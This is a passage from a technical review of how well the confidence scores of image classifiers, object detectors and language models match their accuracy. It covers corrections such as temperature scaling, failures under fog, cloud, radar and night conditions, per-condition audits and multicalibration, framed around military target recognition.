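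Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in safety-critical uses such as medicine, but that depends on the losses from each kind of mistake. With the losses behind the earlier threshold of 0.9, a crew that sees 0.85 on boxes that are hostile 95% of the time will hold back, and lose 0.5 more per box on average than if it had acted. A defender facing an incoming vehicle could lose much more by holding back. ECE has no sign, so a commander given only "ECE 0.09" can't tell whether his crews will tend to act too readily or hold back too often.

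Label smoothing, a change to the training labels, is one possible source of underconfidence. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the true category and 0 for every other category. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of that 1 and spreads it evenly across all the categories. With four categories and a share of 0.1, the target becomes 0.925 for the true category and 0.025 for each of the others. The network no longer gains by pushing its scores towards 1, which counteracts overconfidence. But *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the same share applies to every image. A network that is right 99% of the time on easy images still has a target of 0.925 for them.

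The results are mixed. In tests by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing cut a ResNet's ECE from 0.092 to 0.040 on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 0.034 to 0.037 on the easier CIFAR-10. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) trained several image models with label smoothing to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans. All of them were underconfident, with fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in eight of nine runs, in one case from 0.062 to 0.031, but the Brier score on the test scans stayed the same or got slightly worse. The models had been 98% to 99% accurate on the scans used to fit the temperature, but the test scans were harder, so the correction raised the confidence scores too far. This happened within a single benchmark, before any move to a different scanner or hospital.

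CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on pictures paired with text, label an image by measuring how similar it is to each description in a list. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that converting these similarities directly into probabilities gives every category almost the same probability, so the top score is far too low unless the similarities are first divided by a small number called the temperature. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. A developer who builds a target recogniser on such a model has to check whether the software applies the temperature before it passes the score to the display.

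Military imagery is probably more like medical scans than ImageNet, because it comes from a few sensors and covers few categories, some with few examples. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of their models on ultrasound, skin, retinal and chest X-ray images. The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the other two, the reverse of the ranking on ImageNet. Corrections after training helped less on three of the four collections. Isotonic regression had beaten temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images. A likely reason is that flexible methods such as isotonic regression need more held-out data, and the ultrasound collection had only 780 images. A thermal-imaging programme with a few hundred verified examples would do better to start with temperature scaling than with a more flexible method.

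### Object detectors

An object detector can produce hundreds of scored boxes for each image. Researchers therefore sort boxes, not images, into bands by score and measure the share in each band that match a real object, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes. They use these shares to compute the detection ECE. A box usually counts as a match if its area of overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold such as 0.5.

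The overlap rule is harsh on small targets. If a 4 by 4 pixel box sits one pixel too far right and one too low, it shares 9 pixels with the true box out of the 23 they cover together. That ratio is 0.39, so the box counts as an error. The same shift with a 40 by 40 pixel box gives 0.91. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared drone images, argues that the overlap test breaks down for tiny objects and trains the detector on a measure that does not depend on size. Scores calibrated to the overlap rule would be too low for a soldier who only wants to know whether somebody is there.

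Some researchers build calibration into detector training through special loss functions, while others correct the scores afterwards. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. They report that on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, a standard detector corrected with isotonic regression had a detection ECE more than 7 percentage points lower than the best specially trained detector, and that the correction took very few resources to build. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also found that correction after training sharply reduced ECE for every model and dataset it covered, and that isotonic regression reduced it more than Platt scaling.

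Processing between the network and the screen can also change the scores' calibration. Detection software usually removes duplicate and low-scoring boxes before it shows the rest. In tests of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the object scores were underconfident before this step and overconfident after it. Developers should therefore fit any correction to the boxes that crews will see, and refit it if they change the filter.

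A crew may also want to know that a treeline is empty, but an ordinary detector has no score for that. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used the box scores of two detectors as a substitute and measured an ECE of 0.99 for regions of one fixed size, close to the worst possible. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.002, but with the same correction applied to regions of other sizes, ECE returned to roughly its original level. A crew therefore can't use the absence of boxes on a screen to judge how likely it is that nothing is there.

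### Language models

Decision-support software increasingly relies on language models, which can supply a confidence score in two ways. Token-based confidence uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, or piece of a word, in its answer. The model computes these with a softmax, much as an image classifier does. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the token probabilities, so the stated number is the only score available.

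Token-based scores are also miscalibrated. After Xie and colleagues adapted Llama3-8B to a set of hard science questions by ordinary training, it answered 81% correctly with an ECE of 0.172. For answers to mathematics problems, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that the usual corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both improved calibration, often by a large margin and even where the raw ECE was high. Both methods require labelled answers to fit them on.

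Stated confidence varies much more between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Some questions required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

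| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, but newer models were not always better than older ones. With only 200 questions spread over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated respondent would have an ECE of several hundredths, so the differences among the top four rows mean little. The gap between those rows and Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, is far too large to be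 due to chance.

Correcting Flash-Lite's scores afterwards would not make them informative. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right. A correction fitted to such scores would turn most of them into similar numbers, like those of the constant detector in the first section. The best models, by contrast, were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25% but guessing right more often than that.

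Harder tasks can bring the overconfidence back. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then attempt them. Its probabilities were far too high, but they were of some use for ranking, since the problems it solved had more often than not received higher probabilities than those it failed. Because the model picked the problems itself, the set may well include a disproportionate number whose chances it had overrated.

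For a system that describes images in words, the closest evidence is *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), which measured the stated confidence of models that take both pictures and text. The general-purpose models were systematically overconfident, with an ECE above 0.25 in most settings. Models designed to reason about images were better calibrated. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the spread in *ConfidenceBench* suggests that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. An army that wants to show its officers a stated probability needs to test the specific model on the specific kind of question.

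### Deep ensembles and their cost on a drone

In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately from different random starting points, run them all on the same image, and average their probabilities. If five networks give "tank" scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45, the ensemble displays 0.80. For detectors, the software must first group the boxes that refer to the same object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations* counts a network that draws no box as a score of 0, so four boxes at 0.90 and one missing box give 0.72.

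Averaging reduces overconfidence. No member gives the ensemble's chosen label more than its own top score, so the ensemble's score can never exceed the average of the members' top scores. The score hardly changes when the members agree and falls when they disagree. An ensemble of underconfident networks will therefore be even more underconfident, especially as ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members. An ensemble of networks like ConvNeXt would also need a temperature below 1.

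*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes deep ensembles as the method that works best in practice for estimating the uncertainty of large networks. It also describes their memory and computing requirements. An ensemble of five networks needs five full sets of weights in memory and five passes for each image, whereas temperature scaling adds one division per logit.

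Running several networks on each image takes a long time on a small drone. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) ran a vision network that estimates a drone's position on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer small enough to fly on one. A single network took 0.18 seconds per image with the whole computer to itself. Five networks of that size run in turn would take 0.9 seconds, in which a vehicle at 15 metres per second travels more than 13 metres. Running them side by side does not avoid the problem, because they compete for the same processor. On a larger Nvidia board, *UfM* (2026) measured the time, energy and memory used by a ten-member ensemble that estimates distances from images. About 90% of each went on the uncertainty estimate, as expected, since nine of the ten networks are there only to supply it.

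Some versions of an ensemble need less computation. *UASTHN* (2025), a system that locates a drone by matching its thermal images to satellite maps, refines each estimate in several rounds and uses all its samples only in the first few. Packed-Ensembles fits several small networks inside one. In the tests reported in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a description of a software library, it needed about a quarter of the computation of a full ensemble, but on one dataset its ECE was 0.093 against 0.038. Developers can also train a single network on the ground to imitate an ensemble and fly only that network. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, this method lowered a ResNet's ECE from 0.092 to 0.075 on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 0.055 to 0.060 on a harder dataset. If the only fault is that scores run too high on familiar data, a fitted temperature corrects it better and uses much less power. The better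 reason to carry an ensemble is that disagreement among its members may reveal an unfamiliar object.

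## Tests under changed conditions

A developer may calibrate a detector's confidence scores on summer footage, and an army may then use the detector in snow. Researchers call this difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use a distribution shift. To measure its effect, they calibrate a model on one kind of data and test it on a kind missing from the calibration data. If the calibration data included snow but pooled it with summer, the error comes from averaging the two, and auditing each condition separately can find it.

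### Why a correction fitted on clear images fails in fog

In the earlier example of temperature scaling, ten clear images each had logits of 4 and 1, and a temperature of 2.16 brought the displayed score to 0.80, which matched the share of top labels that were right. Suppose the same camera is used in fog. The logits are now 3.5 and 1, and the top label is right on only six images in ten. The software still divides by 2.16, so it displays 0.76.

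No single temperature suits both fog and clear images. The software would need a temperature of about 6.2 to display 0.60 in fog, but at that temperature it would display 0.62 on clear images, where the labels are right 80% of the time.

Fitting the temperature on clear images amounts to recording how often the label was right at a given gap between the logits. In fog the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.5, and the software treats the foggy image like a clear one with a gap of 2.5, so the score falls a little. The rest of the loss in accuracy doesn't change the logits, so it can't affect the score. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also convert raw scores by a rule learned on clear images, so they fail for the same reason, as does a prediction set whose cut-off comes from clear images.

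Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration carries over to new conditions if and only if the predictions at each score are right as often as they were in the old conditions. Their proof applies when the same image would still have the same chance of each label.

They also construct a case in which the inputs change but the calibration doesn't. The input is a single number, centred on −0.5 in the old data and on 0.5 in the new. The score and the true chance depend only on the number's distance from zero. An input of −1 or 1 gets a score of 0.75, but the true chance at both is 0.5. The new data has more inputs near 1 and fewer near −1, but a score of 0.75 is still too high by 0.25. A change of conditions doesn't always damage calibration, so its effect has to be measured.

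### Corrupted photographs

In an early large test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs, fitted temperature scaling on clean images, and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five severities each.

Temperature scaling kept expected calibration error (ECE) low at low severities. Its ECE rose substantially as severity increased, but it remained better than no correction. Ensembles of ten networks also got worse, but they had the lowest ECE at high severities, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' extra size does not explain their advantage. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, most methods also gave confident labels to images that were not digits.

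ECE can fall under shift because a network has become less accurate. Minderer and colleagues observed that a network that is underconfident on clean images can seem better calibrated on corrupted ones. The ConvNeXt network described earlier was right on 86% of clean images, with an average score of about 0.77. If dust cut its accuracy to 77% and left its scores unchanged, the gap between its average score and its accuracy would disappear. If more dust cut its accuracy further, with the scores still unchanged, the network would become overconfident.

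*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* found that a change in conditions can improve calibration when it makes the detection task easier. When a change made calibration worse, the detectors' outputs gave no sign of it, so an operator who watched only the scores would not know they had become unreliable.

### Satellite images under simulated cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and overhead images. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They trained a simple output layer on top of each encoder to classify scenes in four remote-sensing datasets. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images, then simulated cloud,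 sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

On clean images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the encoders trained on satellite images and 0.038 for those trained on photographs. The table gives the results under cloud of severity 3.

| Encoders | ECE on clean images | ECE under cloud | ECE under cloud after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
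| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. Accuracy was 15% under sensor noise of the same severity and 66% under motion blur.

Temperature scaling probably changed the scores very little. They were already within about 0.04 of accuracy on the clean images, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1, the value that leaves scores unchanged.

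For an encoder called Prithvi, an ensemble that averaged five output layers lowered ECE by 0.026 at cloud severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. This was a weaker kind of ensemble than the one in the 2019 study because all five layers shared one encoder, so any distortion from cloud in the encoder's output would affect every member. The result therefore doesn't show how an ensemble of complete networks would perform under cloud.

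The researchers also replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that considers many functions that could fit the training data instead of just one. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, but on clean images it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A crew would therefore see less misleading scores in heavy cloud but worse ones in clear conditions, and the display would not show which conditions applied.

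Ranking predictions by score didn't work either. On clean data, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores raises accuracy on the rest. As the corruption became more severe, this gain shrank to zero and, for some encoders, turned slightly negative. An analyst who rechecked only the low-scoring images would have missed many of the errors that mattered, because they had high scores. For the satellite-trained encoders, about 14% of corrupted test images received a wrong prediction with a score above 0.9, even counting only the half of the images that corruption had moved furthest from their clean versions. For the photograph-trained encoders, the figure was about 6%.

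Lehmann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the satellite-trained encoders' output changing less under corruption. The similarity between clean and corrupted versions was about 0.82 for these encoders and about 0.61 for the other group. If the encoder's output barely changes, the logits barely change, and the score stays high while the label becomes wrong, as in the fog example. The evidence is a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its output also changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in design and size, so the training images may not be the cause.

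A buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing the model that is best calibrated on clean data. The ranking of the 16 encoders by clean ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking by ECE under cloud of severity 3, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones). The best choice also depended on the corruption. Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE under cloud, at 0.09, but ranked near the middle under motion blur. Most developers don't publish the figures a buyer would need. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that present geospatial models and found no calibration measure in any of them.

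### Detectors in bad weather and in a second city

Finding the vehicles in a scene is harder than classifying the whole scene. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors built for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Both detectors place three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. The researchers fitted corrections on clean data, separately for each category of object, and tested them on ten simulated corruptions of the sensor data at three severities. They also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and ran it on scenes from Singapore.

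The table gives the detection ECE of the camera detector. A box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre.

| Correction, fitted per category | Clean data | Corrupted data | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Platt scaling | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
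| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

Corruption added between 0.04 and 0.05 to the error in every row. Isotonic regression reduced the error by about 0.056 on both clean and corrupted data, so it corrected the miscalibration that the detector has in all conditions but not the error that corruption adds. Lehmann's encoders were already well calibrated on clean data, which would explain why correcting them did not help under cloud. Correction on clean data is still worth doing, but the corrected ECE is only a lower bound on the error in bad weather.

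Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected scores under corruption as close to the uncorrected ones. That fits the versions that applied one correction to all categories, with an ECE of about 0.12 against 0.13, but not the per-category versions in the table. The corrupted figures are averages over ten corruptions and three severities, so the ECE in the worst conditions was presumably higher than 0.074.

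The paper's own contribution, a familiarity measure, compares the detector's internal description of each object with those of correctly detected training objects and adjusts the score if the match is poor. Unlike a fixed temperature, this information changes with the conditions. The measure cut ECE from 0.051 to 0.036 in Singapore but hardly helped under corruption. The version in the table took 9 milliseconds for 300 objects on a data-centre processor. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and had an ECE of 0.074 under corruption, the same as ordinary isotonic regression.

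In this setting, an ensemble of six camera detectors did worse than one uncorrected detector even on clean data. Its ECE was 0.091, compared with 0.086 for the single detector, and it detected objects less accurately. The step that merges the six sets of boxes combined neighbouring objects. A column of closely parked vehicles would probably cause the same problem, so the good results of ensembles on photographs may not apply to a target detector.

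All of these corrections work on boxes that the detector has already drawn. Suppose smoke hides most of a group of 100 vehicles, and the detector draws 30 boxes scored 0.90, of which 27 are right. Its detection ECE is zero, although it has missed 73 vehicles. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that, for this reason, correcting only the scores of existing boxes may not be enough. In its tests with distorted images, detection ECE did not follow the pattern seen in classifiers, but the paper's three proposed measures did. A report that a detector stays calibrated in smoke should therefore also give the share of vehicles it found.

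### Methods designed for shift

Adapting a model to new conditions doesn't automatically repair its confidence scores. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across different settings, notes that calibration can get worse even when adaptation succeeds in making the network represent the original and new data similarly. Many adaptation methods also use the detector's own high-scoring boxes as training labels, so if the detector is overconfident in the new setting, they train it on its mistakes.

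Dong and colleagues use their condition to build a training method, which requires unlabelled images from the new setting. A second output layer estimates the chance of each label, and a penalty pushes the average estimate within each band of scores to be the same for old and new images. They tested the method on digit collections, on photographs versus paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same things, and on ImageNet photographs versus sketches.

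The table shows their results for a small network that learned digits from two collections and then had to read a third.

| New digits | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dong and colleagues | Training with labels from the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (MNIST) | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Handwritten (USPS) | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

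Temperature scaling barely changed ECE, while the new method cut it by about two thirds. On the house numbers, the new method still left scores and accuracy more than 20 points apart on average. It also can't help on the first day in a new theatre, before anyone has recorded footage there. Verified labels from the new collection brought ECE down to 0.015 or less in all three cases, so a programme that can collect even some labelled footage in the new conditions should do that first.

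The method described earlier, which anchors a network to an early, better-calibrated copy of itself, needs no data from the new setting. Xie and colleagues tested it on corrupted photographs, where its ECE was lower than that of most rival methods at every level of corruption. They also used it to adapt the language model Llama3-8B to easy science questions, then tested the model on other question sets. The anchored model's ECE was 0.017 on the easy questions. It was 0.093 on harder science questions, against 0.183 with ordinary training, and 0.125 on common-sense questions, against 0.254. Anchoring roughly halved the error on both new sets, but ECE was still five to seven times higher than on the easy questions.

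### Radar and infrared

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The standard test of vehicle recognition in these images is MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks trained on images taken from 17° above the horizontal reach about 99% accuracy on images taken from 15°.

Researchers have long used harder tests. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, describes the most cited one, in which models train on three vehicles at 17° and are tested at 30° and 45°. Other tests add noise, hide part of the vehicle, or use a different version of the same vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) tests four vehicles at 30° and several configurations of others. Both papers report accuracy on these tests but not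 calibration.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, shows how large the changes in accuracy can be. He trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, from ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, then tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. In some runs he blanked out the vehicle or everything around it.

| Image given to the network | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
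|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Random guessing would give 2.5%. The network had learned to recognise vehicles partly by the ground they stood on, which reduced its accuracy in new scenes, where it did better with the background removed. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more in the standard tests, and reached only 16.8% in the new scenes. As with the satellite-trained encoders, pretraining on the right kind of image did not make the network robust to a change of scene.

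Viewing angle had a similar effect. With the same number of training images throughout, accuracy was 83% to 89% at the training angle, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Recognition of the affected vehicles was worse still when only a few types had gaps in their data. At a 45° gap, vehicles with no training images from the test angle were recognised 22.4% of the time if all types shared the gap, but only 9.0% if most other types had images from that angle. In the second case, the network misclassified most images of these vehicles as types it had been trained on from that angle. An army is likely to have this kind of image library, with its own vehicles photographed from every angle and an enemy's from only a few.

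Shaya reports accuracy but not confidence scores. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the accuracy, so with 22.8% accuracy in new scenes, an ECE of 0.10 or less would require an average score of 0.33 or lower. The same network was 97% accurate in familiar scenes. An average that low seems unlikely given how little scores fell in the cloud tests, but only a measurement on radar could confirm this.

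*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) measures ECE for detecting people in infrared. It compares detectors given a true thermal channel with detectors given a shuffled or constant one, which tests what the channel contributes but not whether the scores stay calibrated in another season or with another camera. The overhead images in Lehmann's study are the closest comparison for drone video, but those models classified whole scenes rather than detecting vehicles under trees.

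### From simulated corruption to smoke, snow and new equipment

Simulated corruption probably works best as a substitute for sensor faults such as noise and motion blur, whose physical causes are well understood. Lehmann and colleagues say their corruptions approximate real changes but do not replace them. Their severity grades also aren't physical units. They tuned the opacity of the simulated cloud for each dataset, so severity 3 doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres, and a commander can't use it to decide when to switch the scores off.

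The grades may also be harsher than many real changes. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark called EarthShift, in which eight geospatial models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance on new regions, sensors and dates. Simulated cloud of severity 3 cut accuracy by more than half. A method that fails at the highest severities might still be adequate in light haze. In the radar tests, however, a real change of scene did as much damage as heavy simulated cloud.

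Smoke is the battlefield condition most like simulated cloud, since both cover parts of the scene with soft-edged patches. But the simulator changes only optical images, and smoke from a burning vehicle can be hot enough to show in a thermal one. Snow is less like the simulated corruptions because it replaces the background. A corrupted photograph keeps its original background under the noise, so a network that identifies vehicles by the ground around them can still use some of it. In snow it would lose that cue, as Shaya's network did in new scenes. None of the corruptions imitates camouflage, which changes the vehicle and leaves the rest of the image alone. Because camouflage is meant to deceive, tests against an adversary are a better guide to its effects.

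New equipment differs most from the conditions these tests cover. A corrupted image still has a correct label on the classifier's list, but a vehicle type missing from the training data does not. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* found that detectors treated new kinds of object as background, with high probability, so a crew would see no box. A classifier that must choose from its list will give the new vehicle some known name. Suppose 100 boxes carry a score of 0.90, and the score is accurate for familiar vehicles. If 20 of the boxes hold a type that entered service after the training data was collected, only 72 of the 100 labels are right (90% of the other 80), and no correction fitted on the old data can reveal this drop in accuracy.

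## Audits by condition: errors hidden in a good average

Some conditions are missing from the calibration data, but a score can also mislead crews in conditions that were tested if the developers pooled the results. Suppose a test produces 1,000 detections scored 0.80, and 800 of them are right. The scores look perfectly calibrated overall, but sorting the detections by time of day shows that at some times the share that are right is not 80%.

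| Condition | Detections scored 0.80 | Right | Share right | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 680 | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Night | 200 | 120 | 60% | 20 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | none |

The errors cancel because day detections are four times as common as night detections, while the night error is four times as large. By day, 40 more detections are correct than the score implies, and at night 40 fewer are. ECE compares the score with the share of correct detections across the whole band, so it is exactly zero even though the score is wrong in both conditions. Calculated separately, ECE is 0.05 by day and 0.20 at night. With 200 night detections, the 60% accuracy at night has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain a 20-point gap.

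The overall gap of zero also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If half the detections had come at night, only 72.5% would have been right, and the same scores would have been 7.5 points too high on average.

### Why the average doesn't describe a crew

Suppose a crew spends three weeks on night patrols and sees 50 boxes scored 0.80. About 20 of them are wrong, but a crew trusting the display would expect about 10. The fleet average doesn't apply to this crew, which has no day detections to offset the errors at night.

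A crew that works by day and night in the same proportion as the test would find 80% of its boxes right, but the daytime error in the scores would not offset the losses from the nighttime error. If a wrong shot has a loss of 3 and a missed target a loss of 1, the threshold for acting is 0.75, so the crew acts on every box scored 0.80. By day that is the right choice, and it would still be right if the display showed the correct 0.85, so the daytime error doesn't change the loss. At night, when only 60% of the boxes are right, acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 for holding back, so the crew loses an extra 0.6 on each box.

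A headquarters can rely on the average to tell how many of the army's detections at 0.80 were wrong last year, as long as the mix of conditions hasn't changed. The average is less useful to a crew, which makes one decision at a time and knows whether it is dark. The crew could learn to discount the night scores, but only if it found out which detections had been wrong, and every new crew would have to learn this again.

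### Gaps by weather, class, background and range

Driving scenes provide the most direct evidence on weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table gives the ECE of three of them. The last column shows how much each detector's mean average precision fell at night. This standard measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

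| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Precision lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

Faster R-CNN's ECE was 0.03 to 0.08 higher in bad conditions than in clear ones, and DETR's was 0.09 to 0.14 higher. Even in clear weather, both models were badly calibrated and DETR was a poor detector. The clear images and the others came from different collections, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of the increase.

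YOLO's ECE fell slightly at night, but the detector found only about 17% of the buses in the night scenes. Lane notes that ECE has a drawback for detectors because they produce large numbers of boxes with scores near zero. Suppose a detector draws 10,000 boxes at night. It scores 9,700 of them 0.01, and 1% of those are right. It scores the other 300 at 0.80, and half of those are right. The ECE is 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009. A gunner whose display hides boxes below 0.5 sees only the 300, whose ECE is 0.30. An audit should therefore cover the boxes that reach the screen. Detectors also differ in how many low-scoring boxes they keep, which may explain some of the difference between the table's rows.

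Pooling object classes hides errors in the same way. At night, the five detectors lost 22% to 34% of their precision on cars but 77% to 88% on buses. Cars made up 2,000 of the 2,908 labelled objects in the night scenes, and buses only 57. If buses also made up 2% of the boxes, a calibration error of 0.30 on buses would change the pooled ECE by at most 0.006. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoid this by calculating the error for each class and averaging the results with equal weight. An army has the same problem if trucks greatly outnumber tanks in its test data.

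An audit that compares groups of images can miss the effect of background on scores. *Correctness Metric Matters*, the study of people in infrared drone images, divided its test images into three groups by how clearly the people stood out from the ground around them. The error, measured as the average gap between a box's score and how well the box fits, was 0.069 for the least distinct group and 0.065 for the other two. The researchers also cut people out of one group of images and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Moving people from the least distinct group to backgrounds from the most distinct group raised their scores by 0.15 on average, and the reverse move lowered scores by 0.11. These tests used only 44 and 36 cases, but they suggest that the same person could get a noticeably different score on different ground.

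An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor averages over boxes or over images. Averaging over boxes gives a cluttered image with 20 boxes 20 times the weight of a clean image with one box, while averaging over images weights them equally. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues for averaging over images because operators inspect images. The two averages differed by only about 0.003 on its data.

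Distance is an obvious condition to audit because it changes how large an object appears. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives a car's size as 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres and only 25 by 18 at 80 metres. Temperature scaling corrects a given score the same way at both distances. No correction based on the score alone could have separated the day and night boxes in the worked example, because their scores were identical, and the same is true of near and far boxes with identical scores.

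Breaking results down by dataset can also rule out an explanation. Lehmann and colleagues found that satellite-trained encoders were worse calibrated under cloud than photograph-trained ones. The extra spectral bands that some encoders used on two of the four datasets do not explain the difference, because the gap was slightly larger on the other two, where every encoder received ordinary colour images. There the ECE was 0.44 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.25 for photograph-trained ones. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that two benchmarks built to test satellite models under dozens of changed conditions report only accuracy.

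Outside imagery, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) audited software that predicts whether an AI agent will complete its task. A correction for the base rate reduced the pooled calibration gap for predictions of failure from 0.106 to 0.042, and the corrected gap for predictions of success was 0.017. But three cells of the breakdown still had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142, and the correction left the largest errors almost unchanged.

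### Correcting one condition at a time

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate correction for each condition. In the example, the software would show 0.85 by day and 0.60 at night.

A developer can also adjust the cut-off below which the software hides a box. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* proposes cut-offs that vary with distance. But cut-offs depend on the data used to set them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that set cut-offs for each class on familiar data and then used them in other conditions. It concludes that neither study's cut-offs guarantee a miss rate in those conditions.

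Separate corrections become impractical when conditions are combined. Two kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, three ranges, three object sizes and five categories make 360 combinations. With 10,000 verified detections, each combination has 28 on average, and rare ones have none.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration sets a requirement for each group instead of each combination. In the same case there are only 17 groups (two for lighting, four for weather, and so on), and one detection can belong to five of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending. For a chosen tolerance α, every group S and every score v must satisfy

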